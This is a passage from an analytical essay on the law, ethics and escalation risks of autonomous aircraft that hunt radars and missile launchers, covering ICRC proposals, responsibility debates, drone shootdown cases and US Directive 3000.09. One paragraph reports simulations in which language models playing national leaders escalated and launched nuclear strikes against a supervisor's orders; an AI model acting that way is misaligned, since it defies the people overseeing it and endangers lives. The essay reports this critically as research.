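An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The people who plan or launch the attack have to make this comparison, including when the target is an air-defence battery in a city.

The law doesn't set a number of civilian deaths that destroying a launcher can justify, but software that scores attacks needs one. If its designers give a launcher 100 points and subtract 5 for each civilian the attack would probably kill, the software will approve an attack that would probably kill 19 civilians and reject one that would probably kill 21. It will do this whether the launcher is about to fire at 40 aircraft or has run out of missiles, although a commander would treat those two launchers very differently. The number of civilians at risk also changes,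 since a block of flats usually holds more people at night than at noon. Attackers also have to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients after a strike cuts a hospital's electricity.

In one ICRC example close to this mission, an attacker launches loitering weapons at enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air defence system. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself, but the commander is allowed to judge each strike in light of what the whole attack is expected to achieve. The whole attack must be an event with defined limits, so the commander cannot count winning the war as the advantage of hitting one radar.

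A commander can satisfy the proportionality rule before launch if the target is in an uninhabited area, because no civilians are at risk. In a city, someone usually has to look at the target shortly before the strike.

### Precautions and the duty to call off an attack

Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target and to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A commander can do most of this before launch.

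The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is harder to satisfy in advance, because the facts that trigger it may emerge after take-off. The duty applies when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC infers that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own, which is a serious legal objection to relying only on prior authorisation.

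The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. An attacker might argue that "feasible" precautions are only those that are practicable, and that nobody can recall an aircraft whose link is jammed. But if a remotely piloted aircraft with a working link could have carried out the attack, the attacker may have been obliged to use it.

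But armies lawfully fire artillery shells, which no crew can recall either. In heavily jammed airspace, the realistic alternative may be a cruise missile aimed at where the launcher was that morning, which would hit whatever is there now. An unmanned aircraft that turns back when it finds the launcher gone would be the more careful choice. The legal answer therefore depends on which other weapons the commander had available.

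### Surrender and the wounded

Attackers must not target combatants who are surrendering or who are defenceless because they are wounded or sick. They must not conduct an attack on the basis that there will be no survivors.

Governments disagree about what counts as surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of intent to surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a sign of intent to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one preparing to fire it. A wounded soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

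A weapon aimed at a radar raises this problem less directly because its target is equipment. The problem returns if the aircraft might attack a second time. The first attack may have left the launcher working but wounded its crew, and medics may be treating them. Nobody could have known before take-off that medics would be there. A commander can avoid the problem by forbidding second attacks in advance. Otherwise, a person should look at the scene before the aircraft attacks again.

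### Review of new weapons

States that have ratified the protocol must determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified it but also reviews its weapons. Officials must carry out these reviews long before any mission, so the reviews require no judgement at the moment of attack.

Reviewers have to predict what a weapon will do in normal use. The ICRC argues that they cannot do so if the weapon's software keeps learning after activation, and considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as probabilities. It wants a ban on any weapon whose effects users cannot "understand, predict and explain".

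A strict reading of that standard might exclude most trained image classifiers. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) accept a "functional understanding", such as a driver has of a car. The user has to know what will trigger the weapon and how to limit it, but not every detail of how it works. This is more practical because testers can find out which kinds of truck a classifier confuses with launchers, even though they may be unable to explain why it labelled one truck a launcher.

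A change that affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new legal review. An air force that retrained its targeting software every month could need 12 reviews a year, in addition to the flight tests. Even after a weapon passes review, the commander must judge whether each attack is lawful in the actual conditions, which may differ from those the reviewers expected.

### The launcher beside a hospital

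Suppose that at 10:00 a commander authorises an attack on a mobile launcher in open country. The aircraft loses its radio link and arrives at 10:40, after the launcher has moved next to a hospital.

The launcher is still a military objective. The law protects the hospital, even if the launcher's crew parked there on purpose. Using a hospital as a shield is a violation, but it does not release the attacker from its duties towards the patients. Whether the attack is lawful now depends mainly on proportionality and precautions, which the commander assessed for a launcher in an empty field.

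If the link were working, an operator could wait for the launcher to leave, ask for a smaller weapon or call off the attack. Attacking at once might be lawful if the launcher was about to fire on an aircraft full of troops and the likely harm to the hospital was slight. The operator would also have to consider whether the missiles on the launcher might explode. Instructions written at 10:00 could hardly cover all this, so deciding whether to attack beside the hospital needs judgement at the time.

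Without a link, the outcome depends on the area the commander authorised. After 40 minutes, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be up to 20 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the commander authorised attacks only within two kilometres of the field, the aircraft does not attack and the mission fails, but the commander has complied with the law.

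If the commander authorised the whole circle, which is 100 times larger, the software may recognise the launcher and attack it beside the hospital. On the ICRC's reading, the commander broke the law at 10:00, because a mobile launcher can be expected to move and the hospital was within its reach.

A lawyer for the commander might instead calculate the average harm. Suppose there are ten hospitals in the circle, an attack within a kilometre of any of them would kill 20 patients, and the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. The areas within a kilometre of the hospitals cover about 31 square kilometres, or 2.5% of the circle, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5. That might not be excessive for destroying a missile launcher. Under the ICRC's stricter reading, every foreseeable strike has to be lawful, including one beside a hospital.

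But by the same calculation, the commander could have excluded all ten zones and given up only 2.5% of the search area. This was plainly feasible, so the duty to take precautions required it, however a court interprets the proportionality rule.

Exclusion zones solve only part of the problem. Launchers keep to roads, and hospitals are on roads, so the real chance that a launcher is inside a zone is higher than 2.5%. A field hospital that opened yesterday may not be on the map, and old images reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. An enemy who learns of the zones can also hide launchers in them.

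### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC (2021) warned that losing human control over force raised humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns, and it has called for new binding rules since then. In a paper written to persuade governments, the ICRC (2026) says it wants to ban only "the most unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

It would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on time, area and number of attacks. A person would have to be able to supervise them and intervene as far as feasible. Where this was not feasible, the weapons would need a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves.

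Unlike Bode and Watts, the ICRC does not require a person to assess every target, so even a Harpy without a data link could probably qualify if it had such a mechanism. Its rules would exclude as targets the shared civil radar, because that is military only by use, and the launcher beside the hospital, because civilians are present.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Because it depends on what triggers the weapon, not on whether people are likely to die, it would not cover a weapon triggered by a radar signal, even if the strike killed the whole radar crew.

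The limits are close to current practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under supervision. Accepting the limits would restrict these forces little today, but more in a war against mobile launchers, which can move into towns. States have not adopted the limits, and the ICRC (2026) reported in November that a treaty conference had failed to agree to start negotiations.

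### The moral case for delegation

Protecting aircrew is a strong reason to use unmanned aircraft, but a remotely piloted aircraft protects the pilot as well as an autonomous one does. Crew safety therefore supports delegation only where jamming is so heavy that the realistic alternative is a crewed aircraft.

Delegation may shift the risk from soldiers to civilians. Suppose a two-seat fighter has a 2% chance of being lost with both crew members, an expected 0.04 deaths. An autonomous aircraft risks no crew but has a 1% chance of a wrong attack that would kill five civilians, an expected 0.05 deaths. The totals are similar, but soldiers accept some danger as part of their job and attackers have a legal duty to take care to spare civilians, so the shift is hard to justify at these figures. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected toll would fall to 0.0005 deaths and the case for the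 autonomous aircraft would be much stronger.

Supporters can also point out that the attacker mainly wants to disable a radar or launcher and gains little from killing its crew, who may have time to run. But crews often die with their equipment. They are lawful targets, and a crewed fighter might kill them too, so their deaths are an objection to the attack itself more than to delegating it.

Speed matters because a launcher may leave within minutes. This supports using fast software to search for targets more than it supports removing human approval, since approving a target may take less than a minute of an hour-long flight. The case for removing approval is stronger if many targets appear at once or the communications link is slow.

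Finally, machines may make fewer errors than frightened people. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that a machine does not have to protect itself, so designers can make it hold fire in uncertain cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and believed they were under attack. An unmanned aircraft could wait and risk being destroyed, if its commander values it less than the lives at stake.

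Software has less of this advantage over a remote operator, who is not in danger either, than over a frightened crew. The fairest comparison is between software alone and an operator using the same software. No public data from war shows how often each attacks the wrong radar or launcher, so Arkin's claim remains plausible but unproven for this mission.

### Who is answerable

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the classic argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Its programmers may have warned that it could act unpredictably, and the commander did not choose the target and could not have foreseen the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow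 concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible, so using such weapons is wrong.

Philosophers have answered him in several ways. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance. That person would have a strong reason to be careful, but agreeing to take the blame does not make it deserved. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons are permissible if they distribute the risks of war fairly, that some would do so, and that responsibility is not the crucial question. Their argument might justify a weapon with a very low error rate, but a bereaved family may still want someone to answer for the death.

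*Warfare* (2026), a discussion of the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that a true accountability gap arises only if a machine commits a wrong "on its own accord", as a soldier might. It points out that no such machine exists yet and that current weapons differ from one another only in degree.

This reply works well for a weapon like Harpy, which attacks signals on a list that people wrote, and for the hospital case, where the commander who authorised the whole circle is answerable for it. It is less convincing for trained software that fails in a way nobody anticipated. Suppose everyone was careful. The commander excluded every known hospital and the testers ran 3,000 trials without a failure, but the software still mistook an ambulance for a launcher and the strike killed the people inside.

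Such accidents also happen with ordinary guided weapons, and the law does not treat every accident as a crime. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people deploy software they know to be unpredictable, the unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. In civil law, a person has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. By that reasoning, a commander could not escape blame by pleading that nobody knew what the software would do. However, the reasoning comes from negligence law, and a conviction for a war crime generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind.

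*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines that difficulty. The system that carries out the attack cannot form criminal intent, and the leading authority does not accept a commander's knowledge of what the system could do as sufficient proof of intent. The delay between authorisation and attack is less of an obstacle to holding the state responsible, because the commander acts as part of the state. But a state can meet the international standard of responsibility without disclosing anything to its own parliament or public.

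The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would be liable for the harm without proof of any individual's intent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) shares her view that there may be no individual with the intent criminal law requires. War torts are probably the best remedy available in the ambulance case. They would compensate the families and give the state a reason to buy safer weapons, although nobody would go to prison.

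### Wood's defence of weapons without supervision

Many critics want human control over an attack as well as someone to hold responsible afterwards. Article 36 (2016), a British advocacy group named after the protocol's rule on weapons review, lists "timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention" among the elements of human control. Operators cannot intervene if the aircraft has no radio link.

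In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026, Ethics and Information Technology) argues that people can have meaningful control over weapons they cannot supervise. Requiring a person's involvement in each attack, he writes, would be a "ban in disguise" and would also rule out existing missile defences. He argues that machines decide nothing, since they only execute processes that people have set up. His test is whether people control the rules the weapon follows.

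Wood's main example is a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out, or require several sensors to agree before an attack. Each limit removes some possible outcomes, until the weapon does little besides what the commander wants. Wood calls a weapon limited in this way a "will-extending" system. If a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and the weapon does so, the commander is responsible for each hit, including any mistaken hit on a bulldozer.

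Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over their judgement. His example is software that recommends targets to officers. An officer approves every strike, but one who simply accepts the recommendations is not meaningfully in control. On this view, an officer who approves a hundred suggested targets in an hour may have less control than one who spends that hour setting limits for a single autonomous aircraft.

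This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human approval always means human control, and it suits a short search for radars in empty country. But Wood's standard for control is low. He accepts that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it negligently. If so, a weapon can be under meaningful control throughout an atrocity, and showing that someone controls it does little to show that the attack is acceptable.

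Wood disagrees with two other philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and people can trace its actions to someone who understands them. The aircraft that attacks beside the hospital fails this test, because the hospital makes no difference to what it does. Wood answers that a grenade does not respond to reasons either, and the soldier who throws it has to think first. That is true, but a grenade explodes within seconds, while the launcher had 40 minutes to move. Wood grants that precautions will probably have to increase with the time and distance between release and impact.

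Wood also limits his conclusion by assuming that commanders are competent and act in good faith, and by excluding weapons that learn in the field. He does not present the argument as a positive case for autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* argues that restrictions on autonomous systems are what make their use responsible, though it acknowledges that deploying such systems and then restricting them to satisfy demands for control seems paradoxical.

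### Should a machine decide on killing?

Some opponents would object even if the software made no mistakes and someone was always answerable. Kayser and Pletsch argue that targeting people by a preset profile undermines human dignity, because the profile is a simplified representation of a person and the choice involves no human moral judgement. The ICRC's 3 December law blog post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), urges a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons on the principle that machines should not decide who lives or dies. About a week earlier, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

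Wood would reply that the machine decides nothing, but this addresses the objection's wording more than its substance. Someone who cares about dignity can agree and still object that, if so, nobody considered the person who was about to die.

A reply that is harder to answer is that war has long included such deaths. A gunner who shells a map square does not consider the individuals in it, and it is hard to see why death from a shell is more dignified than death from an autonomous drone. Opponents can answer that the gunner at least decided to fire at that place and time. This distinguishes the gunner from a commander who releases a weapon for nine hours, but barely from one who releases it for ten minutes over a small area.

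The dignity argument is much weaker for radars, because the profile represents a radio signal and the software does not reduce a person to a pattern. Neither PAX nor the ICRC proposes to ban attacks on military equipment on dignity grounds. Anyone who believes that every killing requires a human decision at that moment would have to forbid Harpy, along with anti-tank mines and many homing missiles.

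### From easy cases to harder ones

Opponents may accept that an attack on a radar in a desert is harmless enough and still fear the weapons that would follow. According to Kayser and Pletsch, ships' guns and similar defences raised few objections, partly because they stayed close to their users and fired at simple targets. A radar-hunting aircraft also attacks simple targets, but it does not stay close to its users. Once armed forces have accepted that aircraft, replacing its list of radar signals with an image classifier for launchers may seem a small step, and adding trucks or soldiers as targets would take another software change.

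Supporters can answer that a fear of later abuse is a reason to forbid the abuse, and that law can treat weapons used against equipment differently from weapons used against people. The ICRC gives two examples of this distinction. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but not anti-vehicle mines. They also banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them in battle, but not lasers for use against equipment.

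The history of mines also supports the opponents. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and most of them decided within a year or two that these restrictions were not enough. Even the 1997 ban has lost Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states since Russia invaded Ukraine. They had given up a weapon that they later thought they needed, and a state losing a war could reach the same conclusion about autonomous weapons. A rule against targeting people would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines, because an inspector can count mines in a warehouse but may not be able to tell which target profiles an air force will load into its drones.

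## Escalation between states

Even a rule against targeting people would leave states free to send autonomous aircraft against each other's radars and launchers. Such an attack could be lawful and kill nobody, yet still start or widen a war. Leaders might take more risks because no pilot can die, or machines on both sides might react faster than leaders can intervene. The aircraft might hit a radar that also serves nuclear forces. A state might also strike first because it fears that an enemy will get through its defences. Researchers have run experiments on the effect of having no pilot at risk, but the other three fears rest mostly on reasoning, supported by a few cases.

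### No pilot to lose

A leader who sends a crewed aircraft near a hostile country risks the pilot being killed, or captured and shown on television. If the aircraft has no pilot, the leader may be more willing to send it, which makes confrontations more likely. But the leader may also be more willing to accept its loss without retaliating, which makes confrontations easier to stop.

Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4A worth $130 million on 20 June 2019. President Trump wrote the next day that he had called off retaliatory strikes ten minutes before they were due, because a general expected them to kill 150 people, which was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. American forces carried out a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The World (2022) concludes that the missing pilot prevented a wider war.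 That fits Trump's account, but the strikes were called off only minutes beforehand, so the absence of a crew did not guarantee restraint.

Two incidents in 2015 allow a closer comparison. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, Russia might have responded more strongly to a second shootdown within weeks even if that aircraft had also been a drone.

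*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) ran the same crisis with seven teams, 28 players in all, to isolate the effect of having a crew on board. The players had military experience, and each team of three to five acted as an American planning staff with 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

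All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one player said. They still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, and one team threatened force if Katunia did it again.

If three of the seven teams would have struck regardless of whether the aircraft was crewed, chance would have put exactly those three in the crewed group once in 35 times. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment. But the crewed loss involved four deaths, so the games alone cannot show whether losing a crewed aircraft leads to a stronger response when its crew survives. Lin-Greenberg tested this in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On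 average, they chose stronger responses for a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been captured or rescued.

The players were American military personnel, and elected leaders may care more about public opinion. The scenario also involved the loss of only one drone, and Lin-Greenberg expects less restraint if losses mount. Another of his wargames suggested that players are more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expect a mild response.

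More flights and more shooting could outweigh the restraint. Suppose a state makes ten crewed flights a year near a rival, loses an aircraft on 2% of them and retaliates for half its losses. It launches an average of 0.1 retaliatory strikes a year. If it switches to drones, makes 50 flights, loses a drone on 6% of them and retaliates for only a tenth of its losses, the average rises to 0.3. These invented figures show how drones could make retaliation less likely after each loss but more frequent overall. Lin-Greenberg expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk on his book.

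#### The lost MQ-1 of May 2026

Events in 2026 did not match the wargame. On the last weekend of May, during a shaky ceasefire, Iran shot down an American MQ-1 drone over international waters, according to US Central Command. American fighters then destroyed Iranian air defences, a ground control station and two one-way attack drones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard retaliated with an attack, probably the one that Kuwait's air defences fought off early the following Monday, as Associated Press' *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and Kuwait is hit* (2026) reports.

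On 8 June the United States lost a crewed Apache helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump blamed Iran. The next day American aircraft struck air defences, ground control stations and radars. Central Command called the strikes "a proportional response" in a statement carried by WOAI's *US Hits Iran in Retaliation for Shooting Down Helicopter* (2026). American forces therefore attacked much the same kinds of target after losing a drone as after losing a helicopter.

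Both incidents came after months of war, and Central Command also cited threats to shipping, so they are poor evidence of what would happen between states at peace. Still, the MQ-1 case shows that a state may retaliate for the loss of a drone. It also fits Lin-Greenberg's warning about mounting losses, since the United States had already lost dozens of Reapers.

### Machines that answer each other

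Suppose two hostile states patrol a border with autonomous aircraft that are allowed to return fire. One aircraft mistakes a glint of sunlight for a missile launch and shoots. The other side's aircraft shoot back and pass the attacker's position to a missile battery, which also fires. If each reply takes five seconds, the two sides could fire 60 replies in the five minutes it might take to reach a minister by telephone.

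Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer describe this danger in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), also examined how greater speed and less human control might affect deterrence. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. A stock exchange can halt trading, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides in a battle. Neither side can test its software against the other's, because both keep their software secret.

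The comparison with share trading exaggerates how fast a clash could escalate. A missile flying at a kilometre a second needs 40 seconds to cover 40 kilometres, and an aircraft that carries four missiles soon runs out. A clash between two patrols would probably end quickly unless their software could call on missile batteries and aircraft elsewhere. Whether leaders have time to intervene therefore depends largely on which weapons they have allowed to join automatically.

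A pause before retaliating can help prevent escalation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. As Lin-Greenberg recounts, President Kennedy said that if they fired on more planes, "we should take out the SAM sites in Cuba by air action". He held back, and the two governments settled the crisis by negotiation. A machine programmed to destroy any site that fired on an American aircraft would have attacked at once. But the Soviet officers had acted without their leaders' approval, so human control of a weapon does not guarantee that national leaders control its use.

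Leaders with time to think can also act on doubtful information. The Apache lost in June 2026 had collided with an Iranian drone, and it was unclear whether the collision was intentional, according to ABC13 Houston's *US says it has begun strikes against Iran* (2026). The US began its strikes while the crash was still under investigation. Who or what was steering the drone is not publicly known, but the case shows how an accident with an unmanned aircraft could lead to a deliberate attack within a day.

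There is no known case of opposing sides' autonomous weapons triggering each other. Automatic naval guns and missile batteries have not started a war in decades of service, though they seldom face another automatic system that could respond. Commanders have good reasons to keep control of when a war starts. A state can also forbid its unmanned aircraft to return fire, which would remove the danger on its side of the border, though it would lose some aircraft as a result.

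*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes related simulations in which language models played national leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and that most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

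These results are a good reason to keep such models away from decisions about war. But the simulated leaders chose national policies, and the experiments did not measure whether weapons would respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene. The models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The argument that a clash could escalate at machine speed therefore still rests on reasoning and on the comparison with financial markets.

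### Radars that also serve nuclear forces

A nuclear-armed state depends on radars, satellites and command posts to detect an attack and order a response. Some of this equipment also helps it fight a conventional war, which gives an enemy a reason to attack the equipment. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done much to develop the argument that such attacks could escalate the conflict.

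*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives the example of a Russian radar that detects nuclear missiles but also tracks objects in space. The United States might destroy it in a conventional war to protect American satellites. Russia would then be less able to detect a nuclear attack and might suspect one was coming. To protect its nuclear forces, it might move mobile missiles out of their bases or put bombers on alert. The United States could mistake those steps for preparations to attack and respond with steps of its own, although neither government had wanted a nuclear war.

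Attacks on American systems could also cause escalation. If China or Russia attacked American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defences, Washington might think a nuclear strike was imminent. Even if it did not, it might fear losing the equipment it would need to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear missiles later. Acton and colleagues call this fear the "damage-limitation window", because leaders may feel they have to act before the window closes.

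An attacker may also hit nuclear forces by mistake. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An aircraft's software could identify the launcher correctly and still be unable to determine which warhead it carried. Acton and colleagues note that navies could use unmanned underwater vehicles more aggressively than crewed ones because no crew is at risk. The same reasoning applies to aircraft, so removing the pilot could make such mistakes more likely.

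#### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 tested part of this argument. On 22 May, drones attacked the site at Armavir, east of Crimea, and damaged at least one of its two radars. Drones then attacked another radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite pictures showed signs of fire around the Orsk site but no damage to the radar. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that a Ukrainian intelligence source justified the attacks by saying that both sites monitored Ukrainian forces.

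That is doubtful, especially for Orsk. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, calculated that the Armavir radar could cover only a small part of the war zone and that Orsk was too far away to help Russian operations at all. He thought a nuclear response was unlikely because it would be so disproportionate and because the early-warning system had some redundancy. But he worried that Russia might expect more such attacks, believe Washington had ordered them, and raise the alert level of its nuclear forces as a warning.

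Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" on 3 June. American officials were concerned enough to complain to Ukraine, but no nuclear escalation followed.

#### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with 117 small drones launched from trucks parked near their air bases. Ukraine's security service had spent 18 months preparing the attack, called Operation Spider's Web. The drones took off inside Russia, so they did not have to cross its air defences. Israel used the same approach that month with drones it had hidden in Iran.

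Ukraine claimed that its drones hit 41 Russian aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the number destroyed at about a dozen, including seven Tu-95MS bombers and four Tu-22M3s. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*, the drones used image recognition trained on Russian aircraft to find and strike their targets independently. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* adds that Ukrainian operatives launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network, so people at least decided where and when the attack began.

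Under Russia's published doctrine, an attack that could disrupt its nuclear response may justify using nuclear weapons. CSIS judged that Spider's Web met this condition, but found no public sign in the days afterwards that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. Russia had also reacted mildly when Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers in 2023. It reacted more strongly when it saw Western support behind an attack. After Ukraine fired Western missiles at targets in Russia in November 2024, Russia launched a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. Russia's response seems to depend at least as much on who it thinks is responsible as on the target.

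The radar strikes and Spider's Web are good evidence that attacks on nuclear-related equipment do not automatically bring a nuclear response, but much weaker evidence that such attacks are safe. Even if each had carried a 50% chance of nuclear use, there would have been a one-in-four chance that neither led to it. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. And Spider's Web left most of Russia's nuclear force intact. By CSIS's figures, bombers account for 586 of about 2,832 strategic warheads, and the seven Tu-95MS were roughly a tenth of the bombers assigned to carry them.

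In a similar case, Iran damaged a large American-made early-warning radar in Qatar on the first day of the 2026 war, hitting at least one of its three arrays, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. The Aviationist (2026) reports that photographs published in April suggested heavier damage than the satellite images had shown. Iran, too, had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. No recent case involves two nuclear-armed states, the situation in which Acton's argument matters most.

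Many Chinese and Russian experts doubt that escalation could happen by accident. Acton and colleagues think this doubt makes accidental escalation more likely, because leaders who dismiss the risk will not prepare for it and may assume the worst about an enemy's attack. They recommend that each government start by making its own commanders aware of the risk.

Planners could exclude known early-warning radars from all target lists for autonomous aircraft. Exclusion is fairly easy for a huge fixed radar, but harder for a command post or mobile launcher whose nuclear role the attacker does not know. In such cases, the attack should require approval from someone who understands the risk of escalation, even if the target is plainly military.

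### Fear of being hit first

If aircraft can get through air defences and destroy missiles on the ground, each side may gain by attacking first. Suppose a state loses 40 points in a war if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy does, and nothing if there is peace. If the state thinks there is a 30% chance that the enemy will strike, its expected loss from waiting is 30, so it should wait. At 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 50, compared with 40 from striking. The state may then attack even though it would have preferred peace. The enemy can make the same calculation, so when one side becomes more afraid of an attack, the other has more reason to expect one.

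If a state protects its missiles well enough that most would survive a first strike, it loses only 50 points if struck first, and it should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. Shelters, decoys and frequent movement may therefore do more to keep the peace than faster retaliation would. Ukraine saved most of its mobile batteries in 2022 by moving them, but when a nuclear-armed state moves mobile missiles out of their bases, it can look like preparation for an attack.

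Israel comes closest to a real case. CSIS explains that Israel, with little territory to fall back on, has built its air force to win control of the air quickly and allow pre-emptive attacks. Its attack on Iran in June 2025 fits that doctrine. But the main aim was to damage Iran's nuclear programme, and Israel's ability to get through Iran's defences made the attack feasible but was not necessarily the reason for it. The case is better evidence that weak defences invite attack than that fear of penetration drives a state to strike first.

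Small hidden drones could increase the fear of a surprise attack because a defender cannot tell whether they are already in place. But CSIS points out that an attacker has to rebuild its secret networks before using such drones again. Long-range propeller-driven drones are less suited to a surprise attack because they fly slowly enough to give a defender time to move aircraft and launchers.

A state that fears a mass attack may also let its batteries fire automatically. This could make war less likely if it convinces an enemy that a first strike would fail, and it lets the state wait instead of attacking. But it also raises the risk of shooting down an airliner or a neighbour's patrol during a crisis, when many aircraft in the sky are not hostile. No study has measured which effect is larger.

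The same pressure is far more dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) reported that China seemed to be considering plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrived. If a state with such a plan lost a warning radar to an unmanned aircraft, its leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear strike was coming.

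## National rules and the United Nations talks

Governments can reduce some of these risks through rules for their own forces or agreements with other states. The best-known national rules are in the American Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise in June 2026. The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons. In November its members agreed to work on an instrument for autonomous weapons until 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

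### What the American directive requires

The directive permits autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". He was talking about the 2012 version of the directive, which Human Rights Watch (2023) says the current version, from 2023, did not radically change.

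The Department of Defense's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

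At the first review, the officials mostly check plans. The design must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it must keep attacks within the intended time and area and account for risks to anything that is not a target. At the second review, they check that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

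Four kinds of weapon do not need these senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles on operations
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

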